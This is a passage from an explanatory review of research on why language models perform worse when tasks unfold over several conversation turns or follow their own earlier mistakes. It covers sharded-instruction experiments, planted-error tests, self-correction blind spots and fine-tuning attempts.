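
In practice, the predictions are reliable only for the kinds of reply that appear in the logs. If the model never revisits an earlier answer, the logs contain no examples of what happens when it does, so the predictor can't learn that a repair at turn 4 would have saved the paint job. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the model's behavior during data collection, for example by changing its tone or the length of its replies. A developer interested in recovery could similarly prompt the model to recheck its earlier answers in some conversations. The developer would then have to correct for the difference in behavior between the model that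 produced the logs and the one being trained.

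## How models perform when a task unfolds over several turns

The third premise says that models do worse late in conversations and after their own mistakes. Low scores on long conversations wouldn't be enough to support the first half of it, because later requests might simply be harder. A fair test gives a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran such a test on 15 models, and performance fell by an average of 39% when the task came in pieces. (Laban also led the earlier FlipFlop experiment.)

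### A snowball problem in five messages

In one of the problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split each instruction into "shards", short messages that each contain one piece of information. The first shard always gives the overall aim. In one example, it asks when Jay will be ready, and the other four add that he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. If the melting comes last, a model that answers one message too early will answer three hours and then have to revise it.

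A language model proposed how to split each instruction into shards, and the researchers checked and edited the splits. They kept an instruction only if performance on the full list of shards was at least 80% of performance on the original, even with the later shards in random order.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it picked the shard that best fitted the conversation and phrased it naturally. The model under test got no hint that more information was coming. A program scored each complete answer the model gave, and the conversation ended once an answer was right or the shards ran out. This rule favours the multi-turn version, since a model can make several attempts there but only one when it gets the whole task at once.

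Laban and colleagues tested models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents. They used 600 instructions and repeated each conversation ten times per model, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

In a control, models received all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. They kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting and rewording explain little of the 39% drop. The 80% rule helped raise this figure, but it also ensured that the shards contained what the models needed.

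The table shows six of the 15 models. The last two columns give the share of single-message performance that each model kept, averaged over all the tasks.

| Model | Arithmetic, one message | Arithmetic, in pieces | Kept in the control | Kept in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 37.4 | 91.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.8 | 67.9 | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 70.7 | 97.9% | 61.8% |
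| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 64.3 | 100.1% | 64.5% |
| o3 | 81.6 | 63.1 | 98.1% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 103.6% | 60.8% |

Every model did worse on every task when the task was spread over several turns, and the two reasoning models, o3 and R1, declined about as much as the others. The self-checking that helped reasoning models in Tsui's tests evidently doesn't prevent this decline.

The number of turns matters less than one might expect. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, and both models already did worse with two. This counts against the view that models fail because they have seen too few *long* conversations, since Meta's preference data, for example, must have contained many two-turn histories.

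Spreading a task over several turns doesn't always lower scores, either. The same two models did no worse when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each new sentence adds to the translation but leaves the earlier part unchanged, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. A preference dataset could therefore contain many follow-up questions and still give a model little practice at revising an answer when new information arrives.

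### Ability and consistency

Because each conversation was repeated, Laban and colleagues could separate what a model can do on a good run from how much its results vary. If *S_1* to *S_N* are the scores, from 0 to 100, in *N* conversations about the same instruction, then

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A^{90} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U^{90}_{10} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

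Aptitude, a model's score in a good run, fell by 16% on average when the model received the task in pieces over several turns. Unreliability, the gap between its scores in a good run and a bad one, rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

These measures are coarse on the four tasks that models can only pass or fail. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in two to eight runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The modest 16% drop in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most instructions in at least some conversations, but performance for the typical user could have fallen severely.

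Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, doesn't fix this. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on single messages fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in the multi-turn version it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

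This inconsistency makes it plausible that preference training could fix the problem, though it doesn't mean that training caused it. If a model given the five snowball messages sometimes answers five hours and sometimes sticks at three, a developer can collect both replies and train it to prefer the first.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues examined the conversations and proposed four causes: models answer too early, rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong attempts, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write too much.

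On the code and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they made their first complete attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. Some of this difference may be because the problems on which models guess early are also harder.

Models' reliance on their earlier attempts is visible in the length of their answers. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to a single message, but later attempts kept getting longer, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer. Even the programs that worked were 27% longer than those written from a single message. Laban and colleagues think the models add to old answers without removing assumptions that the user has since contradicted.

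The summaries cite their documents, so the citations were used to examine how models treat the middle of a conversation. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from turn 2 or 3. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest, perhaps because a long reply contains more guesses that can interfere with later answers.

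A further experiment gives better evidence that the conversation history itself harms performance. Laban and colleagues added a final turn in which the user repeated every shard. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no prior conversation. If conversations that had already succeeded stopped there, the repetition corrected about 43% of the failures. A fresh start would have corrected at least 78% of them, even if every instruction GPT-4o fails from a plain list was among those failures. The model had the same facts in both cases, so the earlier exchanges must have caused the difference. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this conclusion. It reran the arithmetic problems without the model's own past replies in the history, and performance partly recovered.

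Preference comparisons could encourage models to answer early and write long replies, especially if labellers prefer complete guesses to clarifying questions, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. In that case, single-turn comparisons would themselves do harm, and the shortage of multi-turn comparisons would be only part of the problem.

The study can't show whether multi-turn preference data helps, because it tested finished models and did not vary their training data. Comparing models whose data are partly known gives a rough hint. Llama 3.1 8B, whose preference data came from multi-turn dialogues, kept 62.5% of its performance, while R1, whose helpfulness comparisons were all single-turn, kept 60.8%. These results show no sign of a large benefit from multi-turn comparisons, but the two models differ in size and almost everything else, which could hide a real benefit.

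Another limitation is that the simulated user supplied information but did not complain about wrong answers, so the test mostly measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted. A real user who read "three hours" might object. Laban and colleagues still expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because real users may never state everything the model needs. The tasks were also all analytical and in English, so the test does not show whether the same thing happens in other kinds of work, such as creative writing.

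### Is the user to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that the models are capable enough and that the trouble lies in the interaction, because users express themselves in fragments and models misread what they want. They split the chance of a given reply into two parts:

$$P(R\mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

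*C* is the conversation so far, *I* is a possible intention of the user, and *R* is the reply. *P*(*I* | *C*) is the chance that the model interprets the conversation as meaning *I*, and *P*(*R* | *I*) is the chance that it then gives reply *R*. If a model fully understands the snowball problem in only half of its conversations, and solves it 95% of the time when it does, it will succeed about 48% of the time, and better arithmetic could raise that to at most 50%.

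According to Liu and colleagues, larger models and better training alone can't close this gap. When users leave things out, the model assumes they mean what an average user would, and a larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user means.

Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and writes out the request in full for the assistant to answer. To teach the mediator, they paired failed conversations with the single-message versions that had succeeded, and had a model turn the differences into a few written rules. Five examples per task were enough, and no model's weights changed. On the code, database, tool and arithmetic tasks, the mediator raised the averages of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking by 20 to 24 points, which is 57% to 62% of what they had lost.

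Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6 in the ordinary multi-turn test, 54.7 with a summary of the conversation, and 56.5 with a memory system that retrieves earlier facts. With the mediator, it averaged 73.9.

Training could still be a cause. The argument about missing information fits the early turns, but by the last turn of these conversations the user has stated everything. Models that got the same shards in one message did almost as well as on the original instruction. Liu and colleagues accept that the model usually has the facts by then but fails to work out how they apply. Training can affect this ability, since the model's parameters determine both *P*(*I* | *C*) and *P*(*R* | *I*) in the formula.

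The mediator's rules are also more general than the theory suggests. One rule is to collect the details the user provided and ignore the assistant's replies. This would help however the user tends to express things, and it directly addresses the reliance on earlier attempts that Laban and colleagues describe. Much of the gain may come from hiding the model's own wrong answers from it.

Liu and colleagues also take a loss of about 60%, which hardly varies between models of different sizes, as evidence of a structural limit, but the original results show models keeping about 61% and losing 39%. Even a constant loss could come from similar training, and Liu and colleagues themselves attribute it to models having learned from similar data. They also attribute early guessing to training, as a sensible response to being rewarded for helpfulness and often penalised for evasive replies. Their theory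 therefore includes a training cause close to the hypothesis.

The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) is a direct counterexample to the earlier claim that training alone can't help. It recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost over multiple turns, although the smallest model did somewhat worse on single messages afterwards.

In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation, that models get lost because a plain transcript doesn't show which messages matter most. Their method scores each of the user's messages for relevance and shows the model those scores before its final answer. It improved average performance in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. But it also shows the model the user's messages together at the end, and Laban and colleagues had already found that repeating them helps.

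### Finding where a conversation went wrong

If old misreadings do the damage, a model that wants to recover has to find them. After a user rejects a proposal, the method of Morosini and colleagues ranks the suspects with a simple score:

$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,\big[1-\tilde\ell_i(x)\big]$$

Here *x* is something the user might want, and *b*(*x*) is its probability given the conversation and the rejection. The term *ℓ̃_i*(*x*) is 1 if interpretation *i* allows *x* and 0 if it excludes *x*. The score *c_i* is thus the total probability of everything interpretation *i* excludes.

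For the user who wanted a flight "not before 6 p.m.", suppose three flights remain possible after the rejection: a direct flight at 7 p.m. (50% probability), a one-stop flight at 8 p.m. (20%) and a direct flight at 5 p.m. (30%). The assistant's belief that the user wants to leave before six excludes the first two, so it scores 0.7. The belief that the user wants a direct flight excludes only the second and scores 0.2, so the misread departure time is the more likely source of the error.

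Morosini and colleagues tested a method for finding where a model misread the user. In a guessing game with planted misreadings, the method's top suspect was a real error in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B to find its own mistakes in free conversation. Recovery took 41.1% fewer extra turns on average when the method chose the suspects than when the model did. They suggest that whatever led the model to misread the user also affects how it diagnoses the mistake.

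This result complicates the idea of teaching recovery through preference data. A comparison that rewards "I misread your departure time" teaches a model to admit that kind of error, but the model still has to work out which of its beliefs was wrong. However, the result comes from a small model, and the method needs a complete list of what the user could want. Such a list is reasonable for flights but doesn't exist for most open-ended requests.

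Laban and colleagues advise users to give up on a conversation that has gone wrong and start a new one. Morosini and colleagues found that restarting took about 42 extra turns on average in their free conversations, compared with eight for the full method. The two findings are compatible because Laban and colleagues tell users to gather everything they have said into the new opening message, whereas the restarts in the other study discarded almost all the information the assistant had gathered.

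### Whether newer models do better

Liu and colleagues' experiment also serves as a rerun of the original test on newer models. The table compares averages over the four tasks used in both studies.

| Model | Year of test | One message | In pieces | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 86.9 | 50.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2026 | 86.9 | 53.6 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 94.0 | 63.1 | 67% |
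| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 96.0 | 54.3 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 2026 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 64% |

The published average for GPT-5.2 on single messages is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1. The 2026 test presented the shards in a logical order and used five runs per instruction instead of ten. These changes probably matter little, because GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in both years. The DeepSeek model kept somewhat more of its performance than R1 had, and GPT-5.2 kept less than GPT-4.1. So the gap on this test did not generally shrink between these generations. Neither newer model is among the strongest of late 2026, and the latest ones may do better.

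Models also did worse over several turns in other tests from 2026. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models do worse when they receive a question in shards, whether or not they can retrieve documents, and a highly capable model can lose its whole advantage over weaker ones. Part of the loss with retrieval occurs because a question in fragments brings up different documents. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the simulated user revises the request during the conversation, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to the single-turn version. Graf and colleagues found that even GPT-5 Chat did worse in multi-turn conversations than in its own single-turn replies.

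The most worrying result on recovery comes from programming. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later turns rarely fixed it.

Scores can also drop only slightly over several turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. It scored slightly lower on the first follow-up than on the second, so its errors did not simply accumulate. Even this six-point drop is uncertain, because the model that graded the answers had no access to the evidence from earlier requests and may have marked reused facts as unsupported.

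One of the four proposed causes may be weakening, at least in some small models. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested four recent open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on 423 conversations. Without intervention, the models answered too early in 92% to 99% of the conversations. The researchers then added a detector that made a model ask a question whenever information seemed to be missing. The detector missed some cases, but conversations where the model still answered too early ended correctly about as often as the others, because the models revised their answers when the missing facts arrived.

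However, asking questions did not reliably help. Even when it asked at exactly the right moments, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 72.1% of conversations, compared with 76.4% without any intervention. Repeating all the user's messages at the end raised its success rate to 83.7% and improved the other three models' results as well. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is using the answers they get. Training that rewarded only clarifying questions would not address this weakness.

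### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a similar decline in safety. It says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model may correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

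One would expect this if safety training relied mostly on short conversations. But OpenAI did not give a cause, and a model could also stop following its instructions in a long conversation for reasons unrelated to its preference data.

OpenAI later claimed that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Without a matching figure for short conversations, we can't tell how much of the gap remains. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice signs of risk that build up gradually over a conversation. A model trained to judge each message by itself could easily miss these signs.

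## Whether earlier mistakes in a conversation cause later ones

Laban and colleagues showed with GPT-4o that a messy conversation history can harm later answers. The history's length, its wording or the mistakes in it could each cause this harm. Other researchers have isolated the effect of mistakes by inserting errors into an otherwise fixed history and measuring what the model does next.

An early mistake can affect later replies in several ways. In the painting job, the model carried one error forward without making a new one. It would be worse if the wrong area also made new errors more likely, for example in the price of the tins. The model might also repeat 22.5 if the user asked for the wall area again.

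### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task so simple that lack of knowledge could hardly explain a failure. The model gets a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, and the user names them in that order, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

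A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that answered 85 and then 54 would therefore get the second turn right. This score counts only new errors, not those carried forward from earlier turns.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model's accuracy stayed at *p* on every turn, the number of turns it could complete with a 50% chance of making no error would be

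$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is about 69 turns for *p* = 99%. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

Length alone could explain this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own totals, in the same format and with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

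The larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got steadily worse as the share of planted errors rose. This is the clearest evidence for the second half of the third premise. The experiment varied the share of wrong replies across a long history, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single mistake at turn 1.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The chat software also removes each chain of thought from the history before the next turn, which may help. In the chains of thought the researchers read, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

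Telling a model to think step by step didn't work as well. Gemma 3 models still got worse as errors accumulated, even when the planted history included worked steps. An instruction to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

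Hiding all but the most recent turns did help a model last longer. This works here because the last total contains everything the next step needs. Most conversations don't allow it. In the painting job, for example, the shopping list in turn 4 depends on the two coats that the user mentioned in turn 2.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures of AI agents (models that carry out a task over many actions) from three existing tests. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. One agent, for example, kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They judged the failures by eye, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

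### A wrong attempt at the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models and found that thinking does not always protect a model from earlier errors. They gave each model a problem with a wrong solution and asked it to check that solution and write a new one. The wrong solutions were fairly plausible because they came from the three open models that did best on each task, on problems those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

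The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all:

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier attempt | Accuracy with one wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The open models lost a lot of accuracy, about two thirds in the case of gpt-oss-20B. The two closed models lost only about three points. GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong attempt on one of the four sets, and the sets contained few problems, so some of its loss may be chance. Cheng and colleagues tested closed models only on mathematics because of the cost.

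Cheng and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the models didn't notice that the earlier attempt was wrong. When the models were told outright that it was wrong, accuracy still fell on most tasks. The researchers also looked at only the runs in which a model had declared the attempt wrong. In these runs, two Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better than with no earlier attempt. But gpt-oss-20B averaged only 30.5% on the mathematics sets, compared with 50.7% with no earlier attempt, even though selecting runs in which it had judged the attempt correctly should have raised its score.

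So even a model that correctly rejects 22.5 square metres might still leave out a wall in its next calculation.

In the Game of 24, a number puzzle, the player combines four whole numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so a program can compare the structure of two solutions. After a wrong attempt, the models' solutions were closer in structure to that attempt than solutions they wrote without seeing it. This happened even when the models were told that the attempt was wrong. They seem to reuse parts of the earlier approach while trying to write something new.

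These wrong attempts mostly came from other models, but gpt-oss-20B also did badly with its own. Its accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its latest answer, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) presented a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply. The user asked a question, the planted reply answered it wrongly, and the user asked the same question again without comment. Some conversations repeated this exchange up to ten times. In a second version, the user suggested the wrong answer while asking for help.

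The researchers tested this on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% after the model's planted mistakes and 39% after the user's suggestion. On programming problems, it fell by 36% and 45%. Each model was given only programming problems it had already failed once, so those results are weak evidence about easy problems. The planted mistakes lowered Gemini's accuracy on the shape problems even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason before answering.

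Models did worse when a mistake was repeated more often. Nam and colleagues ran three small open models on six multiple-choice tests and found that scores fell by an average of 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and 24% to 62% after five. The models were often just copying the planted answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 75% of the wrong choices made by seven small models matched the planted answer after ten repetitions. The figure would have been 33% if the models had chosen evenly among the three wrong options.

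A model's accuracy on a question without planted errors was a poor predictor of how well it resisted such errors. The test is somewhat artificial, since a real user who asked the same question five times would probably explain why. Without an explanation, a model might take the repeated question as a request for the same answer.

### Why thinking helps in one test and not in another

Qwen3 in thinking mode was unaffected by a hundred wrong totals, but in tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 16 points lower when given one wrong solution. The type of error probably explains much of this difference. A model can add up the words again without considering how a wrong total was reached, but a wrong solution contains a series of plausible steps towards an answer to the same problem. The instructions also required the model to read and check those steps, so it couldn't ignore them.

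The instructions may also partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's mixed results. It lost about three points in the mathematics test, where the prompt told it to check the attempt. It was more vulnerable when Nam and colleagues planted an answer without warning, but they also used different problems and limited its thinking. Cheng and colleagues found that an explicit checking step helped the open models somewhat but did not restore their original accuracy.

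The painting job is closer to the harder tests. The wrong wall area looks like a sensible calculation, and every later answer depends on it. A reasoning model may well catch the error, but success with running totals is weak evidence that it will. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to fix it. In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui tries to rule this out by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. The errors range from 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

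If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it has what Tsui calls a self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}$$

Here *P* is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the easiest questions, Llama 3.1 8B did so 79.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 13.6% of the time when it was the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.136/0.797, or 83%. A blind spot of zero would mean that the model reached the right answer equally often in both cases.

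The average of 64.5% covers 14 non-reasoning models. Two closed models did somewhat better, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. On the easiest questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off corrected 0.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. On grade-school mathematics, it raised average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% the models reached when the error was in the user's message. The models evidently could make most of these corrections but usually didn't without the added word. But every item in the test contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

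Tsui then looked for the cause inside two small models. He measured the average difference between a model's activations after an error in its own reply and its activations after the same error in the user's message. While the model was processing its own error, he shifted its activations towards those that followed user errors. On the grade-school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%.

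The shift closed less than half the gap to the 65.2% the model scored when the error was the user's. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

The two versions of Tsui's test differ both in who made the error and in where the model starts writing. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new reply, but when the error is its own, it has to correct itself partway through one. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these differences.

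The results from Nam and colleagues suggest that starting a new reply matters. Their models did so in both versions, and on the shape problems, planted mistakes did no more harm when they were the model's own than when they were the user's. The blind spot may therefore be smaller in turn 4 of the painting job than midway through the reply that first gives 22.5. Errors from earlier turns still did considerable harm, but perhaps not because the model treated them as its own.

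### What fine-tuning changed

The case that Tsui makes against the training data rests partly on his counts of correction words. His more direct evidence is the SFT that reduced one model's blind spot by 76.0%. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the 5,306 examples were short reasoning traces. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. The two accuracies before and after training show how much of this happened:

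| Questions | User's errors corrected, before → after | Own errors corrected, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

Most of the improvement is real, because the model corrected far more of its own errors on all three sets. But on the two easier sets, it also became 10 to 12 points worse at correcting the user's errors. If it had stayed as good at correcting the user's errors, the blind spot after training would have been 22% instead of 9% on the easiest questions, and 44% instead of 35% on grade-school mathematics.

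More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model must have learned a general habit rather than the answers to similar problems. It is less certain that this habit is correcting errors, because a model also learns from reasoning traces to work through a problem at length before it answers. Tsui attributes a large share of the gain to the corrections in the traces, but notes that the rest of the text contains something similar, such as ruling out wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

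The experiment supports the claim that suitable training can reduce the blind spot, but a successful fix doesn't establish the cause. The training was supervised and Tsui didn't vary any preference data, so the experiment doesn't show that preference data created the blind spot. The test also ends with the reply that contains the error, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model would go back and correct a mistake from three turns earlier.

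The make-up of the training data may not fully determine whether a model recovers from earlier mistakes. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after a planted error 84.3% of the time in thinking mode and 11.7% of the time with thinking turned off, even though it was the same model with the same training. What it had learned about correction in one mode did not carry over to the other, so a developer who adds examples of corrected errors to one kind of data can't assume that they will help in every setting.

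Natural errors are also much harder to fix than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. When the user's message contained planted errors, the 14 models averaged between 62% and 91%, depending on the questions.

Removing the blind spot would therefore have fixed only a small share of these natural errors. In the other cases, the model may not have known the right answer, or it may have failed to use what it knew. The sample excludes errors that models corrected unprompted, so the figures don't measure the overall rate of recovery. They do suggest that some failures that look like missing practice in recovery come from an ordinary lack of ability.

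### Continuing in the manner of the history

Pretraining may also explain these effects. A model trained to predict the next token learns to continue a text as it began, and careless arithmetic is more likely to be followed by more careless arithmetic than by a flawless calculation. Such a model might do worse after errors even without preference-based fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues propose this explanation for self-conditioning. Cheng and colleagues similarly attribute contextual drag to a reliance on coherent context that models acquire in pretraining.

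If this is right, models should follow good examples as readily as bad ones, and they largely do. Correct attempts generally improved scores in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Nam and colleagues found copying even on open-ended questions, where no answer was wrong. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro each question 50 times, it gave an average of 49 different replies. After the model had seen one of its own replies five times in the conversation history, the average fell to eight.

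Next-token prediction might also explain why models correct users more readily than themselves. Writers often contradict other people, but they usually delete their own mistakes rather than correct them in the next line. That would fit the conjecture in *Physics of Language Models* that the training text contains too few corrections.

Developers use post-training to override habits from pretraining, yet this one survives. Nam and colleagues tested whether preference training could remove it. They trained three small chat models with ordinary DPO, and separately with DPO on histories that contained planted mistakes. The table gives average accuracy after three planted mistakes, with science and general knowledge in the first column and questions about people's thoughts and motives in the second.

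| Training | Logical reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| DPO with planted mistakes | 41.7% | 55.0% |

These models already had the weakness before ordinary DPO, and DPO did little to change it. Adding mistakes to the conversation histories helped a great deal with social questions but hardly at all with the others.

This is the planted-error experiment that comes closest to testing the hypothesis, because it changes what the preference data contain. But the planted answer in the test is always wrong, so a model could raise its score by avoiding any answer already in the conversation. Nam and colleagues also report that, despite the gains, the models didn't reliably become better at correcting themselves over successive attempts.

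Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained gpt-oss-20B to start afresh after finding an error. They used supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 examples, half with a wrong earlier attempt and half with a correct one. Accuracy after a wrong attempt rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. When the earlier attempt was correct, the model did worse than it had before training, because it had become too ready to discard correct work despite the balanced examples.

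A more decisive experiment would plant the same errors in conversations given to a pretrained model and to its SFT and preference-tuned versions. If the pretrained model already did as badly as the finished one, the preference data would at most have failed to fix the problem. If the errors hurt performance more after preference tuning than before it, the preference data would be part of the cause. Yao and colleagues compared checkpoints this way to study how models abandon correct answers, and the same open models would suit this experiment.

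## What changes when multi-turn conversations are added to the training data

The fourth premise is that models are weak in conversation because of the make-up of the preference data. Early evidence comes from comparing pretrained models with their finished chat versions. More recent experiments compare copies of one model trained with and without added conversations.

### Pretrained and chat models in 2023

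*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on 586 problems in reasoning, programming and a text-based household game. Each model had up to five turns and two attempts at a solution per problem. In each turn it could run Python code or propose a solution, and a simulated user told it if its first solution was wrong. In a second version, GPT-4 also gave the model advice as it worked.

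Over several turns, Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which had gone through SFT and RLHF, solved fewer problems than the pretrained models they came from. At 70 billion parameters, success within five turns fell from 26.4% to 17.9%, and with GPT-4's advice it fell from 35.3% to 26.6%. With only one turn, the chat model did slightly better (4.3% against 1.9%). This is the pattern one would expect if fine-tuning had neglected conversation.

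But Llama 2's preference data came from dialogues averaging 3.9 turns, so a shortage of multi-turn comparisons is an unlikely explanation. The results by type of problem, without advice, also suggest a narrower cause:

| Llama 2 model | Reasoning, pretrained → chat | Household game, pretrained → chat | Programming, pretrained → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.9% → 13.6% | 35.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
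| 13B | 3.5% → 19.6% | 50.0% → 3.7% | 5.2% → 2.2% |
| 70B | 18.7% → 20.2% | 59.0% → 21.6% | 12.5% → 8.8% |

All three chat models got better at reasoning over several turns. The 70B model's 8.5-point drop came almost entirely from the household game. Formatting may explain some of the losses, since the 7B chat model sometimes wrote replies that the test software couldn't read.

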